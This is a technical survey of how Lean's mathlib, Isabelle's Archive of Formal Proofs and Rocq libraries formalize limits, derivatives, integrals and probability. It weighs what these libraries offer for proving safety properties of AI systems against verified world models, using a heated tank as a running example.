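# Formalized Analysis, Probability and Physics in Proof Assistants: What Exists and What Verified Models of Physical Systems Still Need

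## Proof assistants, their libraries and the idea of a verified world model

A proof assistant is a computer program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every step of each proof. Such programs have existed since Automath in the late 1960s. Their users have built large libraries of checked mathematics, so people can cite a standard theorem instead of proving it again. Much of this mathematics is analysis and probability, which engineers and physicists use to model physical systems. Some AI safety researchers want to prove that an AI system will behave safely in such a model. Whether they can depends partly on which definitions and theorems the libraries already contain, how general they are, and whether anyone maintains them.

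### What a proof assistant checks

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In theory a person could check a proof this way by hand, but the number of steps makes it hopeless. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest packing of equal spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines even with a computer doing the checking.

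The user supplies definitions, statements and proofs. Here is a complete example in Lean, one of the main proof assistants, cut down from one by Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026), in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*:

```
noncomputable def kineticEnergy (m v : ℝ) : ℝ := m * v ^ 2 / 2

theorem energy_nonneg (m v : ℝ) (hm : 0 ≤ m) :
    0 ≤ kineticEnergy m v := by
  unfold kineticEnergy
  positivity
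```

The first line defines the kinetic energy of a mass $m$ with velocity $v$, both real numbers. The word `noncomputable` marks a definition that Lean can't compile into a program, which is common with real numbers. The theorem states that kinetic energy is never negative. Its hypothesis `hm` requires the mass to be non-negative, and anyone who applies the theorem to a particular mass has to prove this. The proof of the theorem comes after `by`. There, `unfold` replaces the name by its formula, and `positivity` proves that a product of non-negative factors is non-negative.

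Commands like `positivity` are called tactics. They can be long, complicated programs with bugs in them, but this matters less than one might expect because a tactic only constructs a proof term, a fully explicit proof in Lean's core language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks the term. In Lean's logic every statement is a type and a proof of it is an object of that type, so the kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the theorem as stated. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, the kernel is kept small so that outsiders can reimplement it and recheck exported proofs independently. Trust then rests on the kernel, which can have errors, and on the logic it implements, rather than on the person, tactic or AI model that found the proof.

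Every proof also rests on axioms, statements that the system accepts without proof. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. One makes two propositions equal if each implies the other, another makes related objects equal after passing to a quotient, and the third picks an element from any non-empty type. Users can declare further axioms, but Lean cannot check that they are consistent. In an example from Lean's *Axioms* chapter, a false axiom gives a one-line proof of 2 = 5.

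Lean's marker for a missing proof, `sorry`, works the same way, by invoking a special axiom from which anything follows. It is useful while drafting but undermines a finished development. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, the editor puts its double check mark beside a theorem even if an earlier lemma it depends on contains a `sorry`. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem relies on, directly or indirectly, including any law of physics that someone has postulated as an axiom.

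The kernel can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. If the 2 in the denominator of the example is changed to a 3, the definition no longer gives the kinetic energy, but Lean still accepts the theorem with the same proof. Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish three questions, which are whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses the intended physics, and whether the assumptions suit the system at hand. A proof assistant settles only the first. The second is usually called statement faithfulness, and checking it requires a human reader.

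### Three systems and their libraries

Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. Mario Carneiro and Johannes Hölzl started its main library, mathlib, in 2017 by moving parts of Lean's core library into a separate mathematical one. mathlib is meant to be a single integrated library for all of mathematics, with research mathematics as the target. On 24 September 2026 the project's statistics page showed 137,019 definitions, 289,120 theorems and 772 contributors, as Krippendorf and colleagues report. The library had 1.9 million lines of code in August 2025, when *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) described how the project copes with its growth. Hales put it at 2.5 million in October 2026, an increase of nearly a third in fourteen months.

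Every contribution to mathlib must pass review. The Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib* asks contributors to discuss their plans on the project's chat server before and during the work. Once they submit the code, anyone may comment on it, experienced reviewers can recommend it, and one of about 30 maintainers makes the final decision. Lean has already checked the proofs, so people spend their time on what it can't check: whether the definitions are the right ones, the theorems are general enough, and the material fits with the rest of the library. Review is slow. In August 2025 about 1,500 submissions were open, and most maintainers did this work alongside teaching or administration.

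Isabelle is older, dating from 1986. Most of its users work in higher-order logic, which is simpler and less expressive than the type theory behind Lean but allows strong automation. General-purpose mathematics is in the distribution, which comes with every download of Isabelle. In *The Archive of Formal Proofs*, a set of slides from 2025, Eberl put the distribution at about 900,000 lines with some 15 active maintainers. Analysis is its largest part, at 176,000 lines. Everything else goes into the Archive of Formal Proofs (AFP), which Tobias Nipkow and Gerwin Klein founded in 2004 and which consists of separate articles, or entries, each with its own authors. Eberl, who is one of the AFP's editors, counted 929 entries in 2025. The AFP's *Statistics* page for the development version listed 1,042 entries by 613 authors in 2026, with about 330,300 lemmas and 5.5 million lines.

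The AFP has more than twice as many lines as mathlib, but this comparison overstates its size as a library of mathematics. Baanen and colleagues point out that about half of its articles analyze and verify particular algorithms.

Review works differently as well. The Archive of Formal Proofs' *About* page describes a collection organised like a scientific journal, with refereed submissions, but Eberl describes a lighter process. Usually a single editor reads the entry, checks that it isn't trivial and follows the style rules, and looks at whether it formalises what it claims to. The editors lack the time and expertise to guarantee that last point. He compares the archive to a data repository, except that its editors promise that every entry will keep working. So a user of the archive can count on a definition to compile, but should read it closely before building on it.

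Rocq was called Coq until version 9.0 completed the name change on 12 March 2025, according to the release notes of Rocq (2025). Its logic is close to Lean's. Its two main analysis libraries have different foundations. Coquelicot dates from the mid-2010s and extends the real numbers of Rocq's standard library, which go back to the early 2000s. Numerical analysts use it and sometimes add to it: the project behind *A Rocq Formalization of Simplicial Lagrange Finite Elements* (2026) contributed one of the algebraic structures at its base. MathComp-Analysis builds on Mathematical Components, a library of about 150,000 lines in August 2025. The package index of Rocq (2026) lists version 1.18.0 of MathComp-Analysis, dated 7 September 2026, with topics from topology and derivatives to measure theory, Lebesgue integration and probability. The index doesn't count theorems or lines, so it can't be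 used to compare the library's size with mathlib's.

Two foundations in one system cause real trouble. *Aligning HOL-Light and Rocq libraries formally* (2026) is an account of carrying theorems from HOL Light, another proof assistant, over to Rocq. The translators had already matched the basic types of HOL Light with those of Rocq's standard library. To reach MathComp-Analysis they had to revise those matches, because Mathematical Components defines some basic types for itself. Then they ran into vectors. HOL Light measures the length of a vector by the Euclidean norm, and MathComp-Analysis by its largest coordinate. To move theorems across, they had to prove how the two relate:

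$$\max_i |x_i| \;\le\; \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i x_i^2} \;\le\; \sqrt{n}\,\max_i |x_i|$$

Mathematicians working on paper would leave this unstated, but in formal libraries someone has to state and prove it, then invoke it whenever they move a theorem from one library to another.

### Where a result can live

A formalised result may be in one of three places. The first is a core library, the shared, reviewed collection that everyone builds on. This is mathlib for Lean and the distribution for Isabelle. Rocq has no exact counterpart for analysis; Coquelicot and MathComp-Analysis come closest. A result may also be in a maintained library that is separate from the core but kept up to date with it, such as the AFP or Physlib, a physics library built on mathlib. Or it may be in a standalone repository, which usually contains code released with one paper.

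The kernel checks a proof by the same rules inside mathlib and outside it, so where a result is kept makes no difference to its correctness. The location matters when somebody tries to use the result a year later. A new version of Lean comes out every month, and mathlib's contributors constantly rename, generalise and reorganise its contents. A renamed theorem keeps its old name for several months, with a warning, and then code that uses the old name stops compiling. Whoever changes mathlib has to repair what the change breaks within the library, but repairs to outside code fall to the repository's owner, who may have moved on. Baanen and colleagues note that if keeping up becomes too onerous, it may become impossible to contribute the results back to mathlib.

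When Isabelle's developers change the system, they rebuild the whole AFP, and whoever breaks an entry fixes it, usually within a week or two. Eberl reports that work outside the archive quickly suffers "bit rot" unless a company or a large research group supports it. He gives Jeremy Avigad's formalisation of the prime number theorem as a sad example. In August 2025, Lean had no comparable tool for testing how changes affect dependent projects, though one was being planned.

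The AFP's promise has drawbacks. A small change to the Isabelle distribution can break many entries at once, and Eberl concedes that this may stifle innovation. The archive also depends on particular people and machines. By 2025 Nipkow and Lawrence Paulson, two of Isabelle's central figures, had retired, and the Munich group whose servers test the archive was soon to dissolve, with no settled plan for funding a successor.

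The other difficulty is making separate formalizations compatible. If two repositories each define heat flow in their own way, a theorem about one definition can't be applied to the other until someone proves that the two agree. mathlib's reviewers try to prevent this by insisting on a shared design, but the AFP's looser rules allow it. Most AFP entries are not used by any other entry, and Eberl describes general facts about multivariate polynomials scattered across half a dozen entries on other subjects. Reuse does work there when authors look for existing results. In their *Brownian Motion* entry of 26 November, Foster and Pardillo-Laursen (2026) took from an existing entry the theorem that gives a random process continuous paths. Size is a poor guide to reusability, now that a machine-written proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can run to 13 million lines, five times as long as mathlib.

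All this affects someone who models a physical system more than someone who wants a single theorem, because the modeller needs calculus, probability and numerical bounds in one proof assistant, applied to the same objects.

### A model against which to prove safety

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gave this ambition a general form. It proposed that developers equip AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees made from three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects its surroundings, including uncertainty about those surroundings. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The certificate might be a proof that no violation can occur, or a proven upper bound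 on the probability of one. A proof assistant is an obvious place to combine these components, with the world model as a set of definitions, the specification as a theorem statement and the certificate as a proof for the kernel to check. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building world models by how much safety they would provide if they succeeded, and they place near the top models that come with a formal proof of being sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws. Whether anyone can write an adequate world model for a complicated environment is disputed, but the mathematics needed for a modest physical system is fairly easy to identify.

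Take a tank of liquid that a computer heats, with the specification that its temperature $T$ must never exceed some limit. The simplest model is

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt} = -k\,(T - T_{\text{room}}) + u,$$

where $C$ is the tank's heat capacity, $k$ measures how fast it loses heat to the room and $u$ is the heater's power. Even to write this down takes derivatives, and so limits; the total heat delivered is an integral. The thermometer isn't exact, which brings in probability: a distribution of readings for each true temperature (a Markov kernel), and a best estimate of the temperature given the readings so far (a conditional expectation). Draughts and fluctuations in the power supply disturb the tank all the time, so the model needs random processes in continuous time, above all Brownian motion and the martingales that help to bound its excursions. Putting such noise into the equation gives a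 stochastic differential equation, whose very meaning depends on a new kind of integral.

If the noise is small enough to ignore, an ordinary differential equation remains, and a safety proof has to show that it has a solution and that the solution stays below the limit. With a thermostat, the tank switches between two equations, one with the heater on and one with it off. In a large tank, temperature varies with place as well as time and obeys a partial differential equation. Hardly any of these equations have solutions that one can write down, so a computer approximates them in small steps with rounded numbers. A proof about the real tank then needs an enclosure, a computed set that provably contains the true temperature. Finally, $C$, $k$ and $u$ are physical quantities with units, and the equation itself is a claim about how heat behaves, which somebody has to state as a definition, a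 hypothesis or an axiom before proving anything from it.

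## Limits, derivatives and integrals

The derivatives and integrals in the tank's model depend on limits. All the main analysis libraries define limits using filters, a concept few engineers or physicists have met.

### Limits by filters

The Lean community's *Topology*, a chapter of an online textbook, counts the kinds of limit. A variable can approach a number from the left, from the right or from both sides, and may or may not be allowed to equal it. It can also tend to plus or minus infinity, which makes eight ways in all. The function's values can approach their limit in the same eight ways, so there are 64 kinds of limit. Limits compose: if $f(x)$ tends to $y_0$, and $g(y)$ tends to $z_0$ as $y$ tends to $y_0$, then $g(f(x))$ tends to $z_0$. This rule involves three approaches, each of eight kinds, so a library that treated every case separately would need 512 versions of it. On paper,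 one proves two or three and says the rest are similar.

A filter is a collection of sets such that the intersection of any two members is a member, and so is any set larger than a member. The sets that contain an open interval around $x_0$ form a filter. So do the sets that contain every number beyond some bound, and this filter stands for "tends to infinity". In mathlib, `Tendsto f F G` means

$$f^{-1}(V)\in F \quad\text{for every } V\in G .$$

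A function $f$ tends from a filter $F$ to a filter $G$ if $f^{-1}(V)$ lies in $F$ for every $V$ in $G$. When $F$ and $G$ are the filters for $x_0$ and $b$, this means that $f(x)$ tends to $b$ as $x$ tends to $x_0$. A single lemma with a one-line proof replaces the 512 lemmas on composing limits. If $f$ tends from $F$ to $G$ and $g$ tends from $G$ to $H$, then $g \circ f$ tends from $F$ to $H$, because for any $V$ in $H$, the set $g^{-1}(V)$ lies in $G$, so $f^{-1}(g^{-1}(V))$ lies in $F$.

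In a chat among Lean users, Commelin, Buzzard and colleagues (2020) recalled that Johannes Hölzl had ported much of this theory from Isabelle. Coquelicot has the same definition under the name `filterlim`. Readers must learn filters before they can check that a formal statement about a limit means what it should, and many working mathematicians have never learned them.

### Derivatives, and points that have none

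The basic notion in mathlib is the Fréchet derivative. Take a function $f$ between two normed spaces, which are spaces of vectors that have a length. Its derivative at $x$ is a continuous linear map $L$ with

$$f(y) = f(x) + L(y-x) + o(\|y-x\|),$$

where the last term shrinks faster than the distance between $y$ and $x$. For a function of several variables, $L$ is the matrix of partial derivatives. For the tank's temperature, which depends only on time, $L$ multiplies a small time step by the slope $T'(t)$, and mathlib's `deriv` recovers the slope by applying $L$ to 1. Isabelle's `has_derivative`, which Fleuriot, Huffman and colleagues define in *HOL/Deriv.thy*, has the same form.

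With this choice, a single chain rule covers slopes, gradients and functions on infinite-dimensional spaces, such as the space of temperature fields in a tank. But functions of one variable need a second layer of theorems, most of which restate the general ones. Users also have to specify the scalars, because real and complex derivatives are different. A newer definition in mathlib does not fix a norm, so people who measure length differently still mean the same derivative.

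mathlib has two ways to talk about a slope. `HasDerivAt f c x` is the claim that $f$ has derivative $c$ at $x$, and it can be false. `deriv f x` is a number. Functions in Lean have a value for every input, so `deriv f x` is a number even if $f$ has no derivative at $x$, and mathlib's default value there is 0. The alternative is to demand a proof of differentiability every time someone writes $f'(x)$, which the Lean community's *Differential Calculus* calls inconvenient. Rothgang and Loreaux (2025), in another chat, added that a well-chosen default makes some theorems true without their usual hypotheses. The rule $(\alpha f)' = \alpha f'$ is an example. If $f$ has no derivative at $x$ and $\alpha \neq 0$, then $\alpha f$ has none either, and both sides are 0. Loreaux also considered letting `deriv` return either a number or "none", but then anyone who wanted a second derivative would have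 to extract the number with a proof, and the proofs would be back.

Now let $E$ be the energy of a system that has energy 0 before time 0 and energy 1 from then on:

```
noncomputable def E (t : ℝ) : ℝ := if t < 0 then 0 else 1

∀ t, deriv E t = 0         -- true, and provable
∀ t, HasDerivAt E 0 t      -- false, because of t = 0
```

The function is constant near any time other than 0, so its derivative there is 0. At time 0 it has no derivative, so `deriv` returns its default value, which is also 0. One can therefore prove in mathlib that the `deriv` of the energy is 0 at all times, even though the energy changes at time 0.

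`HasDerivAt` fixes the statement, because it would require the difference $|E(h) - E(0)|$ to shrink faster than $|h|$ as $h \to 0$, and the difference is 1 for every negative $h$. Another fix is to keep `deriv` and add the hypothesis `Differentiable ℝ E`, which is false for this $E$. mathlib's theorem that a function with zero derivative is constant has the same hypothesis, so it cannot be used to derive the false conclusion $E(-1) = E(1)$. But a reader could still mistake the `deriv` statement alone for conservation of energy.

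mathlib also contains a proof that $f$ is differentiable wherever `deriv f` isn't 0. A default value can therefore pass for a slope only where the slope is supposed to be 0, and unfortunately a conservation law is exactly that sort of claim.

The effect of `deriv` also depends on whether it appears in a hypothesis or a conclusion. Suppose a modeller takes the tank's equation, written with `deriv T t`, as a hypothesis about $T$. At the steady temperature $T_{\text{room}} + u/k$, the right-hand side is 0. Now take a tank that stays at this temperature up to and including some moment, then jumps to an arbitrary temperature and obeys the equation from there. It satisfies the formal equation at every instant, including the jump, where `deriv` is 0 because $T$ is not differentiable. The claim that the temperature stays below its safety limit is therefore false, so the modeller fails to prove it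 and may find out why. In the energy example, `deriv` is in the conclusion, and the proof succeeds with no sign of a problem.

### Coquelicot's computed limits

In Rocq's standard library, the derivative is a function of $f$, $x$ and a proof $H$ that $f$ is differentiable at $x$, so a second derivative contains proofs inside proofs. Boldo, Lelay and Melquiond (2012), in *Improving Real Analysis in Coq*, encountered this problem while verifying a C program that solves the wave equation. The libraries of HOL Light and Isabelle avoid it with Hilbert's epsilon, an operator that picks some object with a given property, or an unspecified object if there is none. Rocq has no such operator, and Boldo and her colleagues didn't want to add axioms, so they computed the limits from the axioms for real numbers that Rocq already had.

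With these axioms one can take the least upper bound of any bounded, non-empty set of reals and decide whether one real is smaller than, equal to or larger than another. To decide whether a property $P$ that can be tested on each natural number ever holds, one sets $a_n = 1/(n+1)$ if $P(n)$ holds and $a_n = 0$ if not, then compares the least upper bound of these values with 0. The bound is 0 if $P$ never holds, and otherwise it is $1/(n+1)$ for the first $n$ at which $P$ holds. In the same way one can decide whether a set is bounded and compute the upper and lower limits of any sequence. The "limit" `Lim_seq` is the average of the two, or 0 in case of infinities. A convergent sequence gets its true limit, and the sequence $1, -1, 1, -1, \dots$ gets 0. The limit of a function $f$ at $x$ is then `Lim_seq` of the values $f(x + 1/n)$, and `Derive` is the limit of the slopes.

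This also gives 0 at the jump, but by calculation. The sample points $1/n$ all lie to the right of time 0, where $E$ is already 1, so every slope is 0. If $E$ is still 0 at time 0 and jumps just afterwards, the slopes grow without bound and the convention for infinities gives 0. The false conservation law is therefore provable in Coquelicot too, and the repair is again to state `is_derive E t 0` or add `ex_derive E t` as a hypothesis. The two libraries differ on $|x|$ at 0, where mathlib's `deriv` is 0 and Coquelicot's `Derive` is 1, the slope on the right. A non-zero `Derive` therefore does not show that a function is differentiable. Coquelicot's documentation, *Library Coquelicot.Coquelicot* by Boldo, Lelay and Melquiond, describes such values as arbitrary. With Hilbert's epsilon, one can prove neither that the slope at the jump is 0 nor that it isn't. This is the safest outcome here, but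 rules like $(\alpha f)' = \alpha f'$ then need a hypothesis or a clumsier definition.

The design helped with the wave equation, whose earlier verification had assumed that a sufficiently smooth solution exists. Because formulas no longer contained proofs, a new tactic could automatically differentiate the known solution formula, even under an integral sign, and up to 20 times where necessary. The integral is Riemann's, a limit of sums over ever finer subdivisions. Boldo and colleagues chose it only because the standard library had it, and thought Lebesgue's would have been easier. The next stage of the project behind *A Rocq Formalization of Simplicial Lagrange Finite Elements* also needs floating-point numbers, which Flocq, a library built on the same reals, can supply.

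### Integrals

mathlib has the Bochner integral, which mathlib describes as Lebesgue's integral extended to functions with values in a Banach space, meaning a complete normed space. The construction begins with a function that equals a vector $v$ on a set $A$ and 0 elsewhere. If $\mu$ measures the size of sets, the integral of this function is $\mu(A)\,v$. Sums of such functions come arbitrarily close to every integrable function, so linearity and continuity determine the rest. Since $\mu$ can be length, volume or a probability distribution, an expected value is an integral of the same kind. Functions that aren't integrable get mathlib's default value, 0.

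This default can make bounds misleading. A heater that delivers a constant 1 watt forever delivers infinite heat, but the Bochner integral of its power is 0, so one can prove that the total, defined as this integral, stays below 100 joules. For non-negative quantities, mathlib has a second integral with values in $[0,\infty]$, which correctly gives infinity here and is safer for upper bounds on totals.

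Isabelle's HOL-Analysis has both a Lebesgue integral and the gauge integral, which its developers ported from HOL Light. Riemann's definition cuts an interval into pieces shorter than some $\delta$, samples the function once in each piece and adds up. The gauge integral lets $\delta$ depend on the sample point, so the pieces can be much finer where the function oscillates wildly. With this integral, the fundamental theorem of calculus needs no side conditions, and any function that is differentiable on an interval is the integral of its derivative. This fails for the Lebesgue integral. The function $F(x) = x^2 \sin(1/x^2)$, with $F(0) = 0$, has a derivative everywhere, but $|F'|$ has an infinite integral over $[0,1]$. mathlib's integral of $F'$ over that interval is therefore 0, while the gauge integral gives the correct value, $F(1) - F(0) \approx 0.84$. mathlib's version of the theorem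 therefore requires a proof that the derivative is integrable. Isabelle's gauge integral is defined only on Euclidean space with its ordinary volume, which is too narrow for probability, so Isabelle's users need both integrals and a theorem that they agree whenever the absolute value of the function is integrable.

MathComp-Analysis had derivatives before it had Lebesgue integration. In *Measure Construction by Extension in Dependent Type Theory with Application to Integration* (2022), Affeldt and Cohen used a general extension theorem to extend the length of intervals to a measure on a much larger family of sets, then developed the integral as far as Fubini's theorem, which allows one to swap the order of a double integral. The integral was not connected to the library's derivatives until *A Comprehensive Overview of the Lebesgue Differentiation Theorem in Coq* (2024), in which Affeldt and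 Stone proved the first fundamental theorem of calculus for the Lebesgue integral in Rocq.

Meanwhile, other researchers built on Coquelicot. *A Coq Formalization of Lebesgue Integration of Nonnegative Functions* (2021) added a Lebesgue integral, and *Lebesgue Induction and Tonelli's Theorem in Coq* (2022) added Tonelli's theorem, the counterpart of Fubini's theorem for non-negative functions. Rocq therefore had several theories of integration by 2022, and a modeller who picks one gets only the theorems proved for it.

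### Harmonic analysis

Fourier broke functions into waves to solve the heat equation, and harmonic analysis grew out of the question of when the waves add up to the original function. In 1966 Lennart Carleson proved that, for a periodic function whose square is integrable, they do so at almost every point, meaning everywhere outside a set of length zero. His proof is famously difficult, and no computer had checked any proof of his theorem by May 2024, when Becker, van Doorn and colleagues (2024) published *Carleson Operators on Doubling Metric Measure Spaces*. The paper proves a more general theorem in enough detail to guide a formalization.

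*Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean* (Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues, 2026) describes how 28 contributors formalized a general form of Carleson's theorem and deduced from it the classical statement for continuous periodic functions, which is narrower than Carleson's own result. They worked between June 2024 and July 2025, almost entirely by hand. The general theorem concerns spaces in which doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its measure by at most $2^a$.

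Their account of other proof assistants shows how little there was to build on. Isabelle and HOL Light had the basics of Fourier series but none of the more advanced tools. Mizar, an older system, had only discrete Fourier transforms. MathComp-Analysis had the Hardy–Littlewood maximal function, but only for functions from the reals to the reals. This function assigns to each point the largest average of $|f|$ over balls centred there. If $B_r$ is the ball of radius $r$ around $x$, and $\mu(B_r)$ is its volume, then

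$$Mf(x) = \sup_{r>0}\; \frac{\int_{B_r} |f|\,d\mu}{\mu(B_r)} .$$

Portegies and Rothgang (2026), in *Formalization of the real interpolation theorem for the Carleson project*, gave the first proof in any proof assistant of the real interpolation theorem, which is needed to control $Mf$. A function $f$ is in $L^p$ if $|f|^p$ has a finite integral. It is easy to show that $M$ does not increase the largest value of a function. For $f$ in $L^1$, one can show only that the set where $Mf$ exceeds $t$ has measure at most a constant times $1/t$. The interpolation theorem combines these two bounds to show that the integral of $|Mf|^p$ is at most a constant times the integral of $|f|^p$ for every $p$ strictly between 1 and infinity.

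The supremum in $Mf$ can be infinite, but mathlib defined $L^p$ only for functions with values in a normed space, where every length is finite. The written proof avoided infinity by using finitely many balls at a time, which led to mistakes. The formalizers went back to the standard definition and changed mathlib. They introduced the extended norm, a length that may be infinite, and rewrote definitions and lemmas to allow it. Portegies and Rothgang count about 5,000 new lines for the interpolation theorem and 2,500 changed lines in mathlib. Their version of the theorem doesn't need subtraction or scalar multiplication on the values, which textbook versions usually assume.

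Becker and colleagues kept every constant explicit, because a constant that is only known to exist is awkward to carry through a formal proof. Their bound for functions on the real line contains the factor $2^{474\cdot 4^3}$, a number with more than 9,000 digits, so a modeller cannot usefully compute an enclosure from it. Keeping the constants explicit did make them easy to improve. When they lowered one parameter from 100 to 7, Lean accepted all the proofs without changes, and the constant in the general theorem fell from $2^{443a^3}$ to $2^{46a^3}$.

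A reader checking that the main theorems match their informal versions needs to read 170 lines of definitions and statements beyond mathlib, out of the project's 35,600. About 9,600 lines are general enough for mathlib, and the rest stay in the project's own repository. By late September 2026, mathlib had merged 111 contributions from the project. The formalization of Hunt's 1968 extension of Carleson's theorem to $L^p$ functions for every $p > 1$ was still incomplete in October 2026. The formalizers had reduced Hunt's theorem to an interpolation theorem for Lorentz spaces, which refine the $L^p$ spaces, but nobody had yet formalized the interpolation theorem.

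## Probability spaces, conditional expectation and Markov kernels

All three systems build probability on their theories of integration, because an expected value is an integral. For the tank, most of the probability concerns how much a thermometer reading reveals about the true temperature and how a controller should respond to the reading.

### Random variables and their laws

A probability space consists of a set $\Omega$ of possible outcomes, a collection of subsets of $\Omega$ called events, and a measure $P$ that gives each event a probability, with $P(\Omega)=1$. The events form a σ-algebra, so complements and countable unions of events are also events. A random variable is a measurable function $X$ on $\Omega$, meaning that "$X$ lies in $B$" is an event for every measurable set $B$ of values. For the tank, an outcome could fix the true temperature and the thermometer's error, and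 the reading would be the random variable that adds the two.

The law of $X$ is the measure $P_X(B)=P(X\in B)$ on its values, written `P.map X` in mathlib and `distr M borel X` in Isabelle. It fully describes $X$ on its own, but not how $X$ relates to other random variables. Suppose two tanks have independent temperatures $X$ and $X'$ with the same law, of variance 4. Then $X-X$ is always 0, but $X-X'$ has variance 8. The individual laws are the same in both cases, so a sensor model needs the joint law of temperature and reading.

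Textbooks fix one space $\Omega$ and reason about random variables on it, whereas mathlib's probability theory developed around measures. In Lean, a random variable $X$ is just a function, and its measurability is a separate hypothesis. Degenne, Ledvinka and colleagues (2025) explain in *Formalization of Brownian motion in Lean* that, to replace the expected value of $f(X)$ by an integral over the law of $X$, a user has to get Lean to recognise the integrand as $f$ applied to $X$ and then prove again that $X$ is measurable. They added a predicate, `HasLaw`, that packages measurability and the law together. The predicate also guards against a default value. If a temperature $T$ isn't measurable, mathlib sets `P.map T` to the zero measure, so the formal "probability" of overheating computed from this law is 0. MathComp-Analysis makes measurability part of the type of a random variable, so this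 problem can't arise in this form.

### Conditional expectation

Two random variables are independent if $P(X\in A \text{ and } Y\in B)=P(X\in A)\,P(Y\in B)$ for all measurable $A$ and $B$. When they are dependent, one of them carries information about the other. The libraries represent information by a smaller σ-algebra $\mathcal G$, which contains the events that an observer can settle. For someone who sees only the thermometer, these are the events that depend only on the reading. The conditional expectation $E[X\mid\mathcal G]$ is a $\mathcal G$-measurable function with

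$$\int_A E[X\mid\mathcal G]\,dP=\int_A X\,dP\quad\text{for every } A\in\mathcal G .$$

The conditional expectation of $X$ depends only on what the observer knows, and it has the same average as $X$ over every event the observer can recognise. In mathlib, $X$ can take values in any Banach space.

The definition determines a conditional expectation only up to a set of probability zero, which causes trouble when one wants a whole conditional distribution. The conditional probability of $A$ is the conditional expectation of the function that is 1 on $A$ and 0 elsewhere. For disjoint $A$ and $B$, the conditional probability of $A \cup B$ equals the sum of the two conditional probabilities except on a set of probability zero that depends on $A$ and $B$. With uncountably many events, these exceptional sets can together cover every outcome, so the conditional probabilities at a given outcome need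 not form a probability distribution.

### Markov kernels

A kernel $\kappa$ from a space $\mathcal X$ to a space $\mathcal Y$ assigns to each $x$ a measure $\kappa(x)$ on $\mathcal Y$, such that $\kappa(x)(B)$ is a measurable function of $x$ for every measurable $B$. It is a Markov kernel if every $\kappa(x)$ is a probability measure. *Markov kernels in Mathlib's probability library* (Degenne, 2025) gives the example of weather that is good tomorrow with probability 0.8 if it is good today and 0.4 if it is bad. A thermometer with Gaussian noise of variance 1 is also a Markov kernel, which sends the true temperature $x$ to the normal distribution $N(x,1)$.

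Kernels compose. If $\kappa$ goes from $\mathcal X$ to $\mathcal Y$ and $\eta$ from $\mathcal Y$ to $\mathcal Z$, then

$$(\eta\circ\kappa)(x)(C)=\int \eta(y)(C)\,d\kappa(x)(y).$$

After a good day, the probability of good weather two days later is $0.8\cdot 0.8+0.2\cdot 0.4=0.72$. A related operation, the composition-product, keeps the intermediate value and returns the joint law of $y$ and $z$. It works for s-finite kernels, which are countable sums of kernels with bounded total mass, and mathlib defines it as 0 for all others. Chaining it is awkward because $(\mathcal X\times\mathcal Y)\times\mathcal Z$ and $\mathcal X\times(\mathcal Y\times\mathcal Z)$, which mathematicians don't distinguish, are different types in Lean. Even stating that the operation is associative requires converting between them.

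mathlib uses kernels for more than textbooks do. Degenne defined independence relative to a kernel and a measure, and got both ordinary and conditional independence as special cases. Each lemma then needs only one real proof. This has a price, since mathlib defines conditional independence only when $\Omega$ is a standard Borel space, roughly one that looks like a measurable subset of the real line. Most spaces in applied mathematics are of this kind. Degenne accepted the loss of generality partly because conditional independence is much easier to handle when the conditional probabilities form a kernel.

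### Disintegration

A sensor model runs from the temperature to the reading. A controller has the reading and needs the temperature, so somebody has to turn the kernel around. The disintegration theorem makes this possible. It splits a joint law $\rho$ of two quantities $y$ and $z$ into the law $\rho_1$ of $y$ alone and a Markov kernel $\eta$ from $y$ to $z$:

$$\rho(B\times C)=\int_B \eta(y)(C)\,d\rho_1(y).$$

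mathlib has this for every finite measure $\rho$ as long as $z$ lives in a standard Borel space. Its general version lets $\rho$ depend on a further parameter $x$ and chooses $\eta$ measurably in $x$ and $y$ together. Decision problems need the general version, because the joint law of the next temperature and reading depends on what the controller has already done. It needs one more assumption, which is that $x$ has only countably many values or that countably many sets generate the σ-algebra for $y$.

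The proof divides the values of $y$ into finitely many cells. If the cell containing $y$ has positive probability, the elementary conditional probability of $C$ is the probability that $y$ lands in this cell and $z$ in $C$, divided by the probability of the cell. These ratios are jointly measurable in $x$ and $y$. As the cells shrink, the ratios form a martingale, and a convergence theorem already in mathlib shows that they converge for almost every $y$. To get a distribution, the proof takes $z$ real and uses only the sets $C=(-\infty,q]$ with $q$ rational. There are countably many of these, so the union of the exceptional sets is still negligible, and the limits at rational $q$ determine a cumulative distribution function. The result extends to other standard Borel spaces because they embed in the real line.

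Mathlib defines the distribution of temperature given a sensor reading by forming the joint law of temperature and reading, swapping the two coordinates and disintegrating the swapped law. This gives the posterior kernel, written `κ†μ`, where the kernel `κ` models the sensor and `μ` is the prior distribution of temperature.

### One reading, with numbers

Suppose the tank's temperature has prior mean 20 and variance 4, the sensor has noise variance 1, and the reading is $y=23$. By Bayes' theorem the posterior density in $x$ is proportional to

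$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(x-20)^2}{8}-\frac{(y-x)^2}{2}\Big).$$

The coefficient of $x^2$ is $-5/8$, which must equal $-1/(2v)$ for the posterior variance $v$, so $v=0.8$. The coefficient of $x$ is $5+y$, so the mean is $0.8\,(5+y)$, or 22.4 for a reading of 23. In mathlib `μ` is `gaussianReal 20 4`, `κ` sends `x` to `gaussianReal x 1`, and the claim is

```
∀ᵐ y ∂(κ ∘ₘ μ), (κ†μ) y = gaussianReal ((20 + 4 * y) / 5) (4 / 5)
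```

The opening symbols mean "for almost every reading $y$", where `κ ∘ₘ μ` is the law of the reading, here $N(20,5)$.

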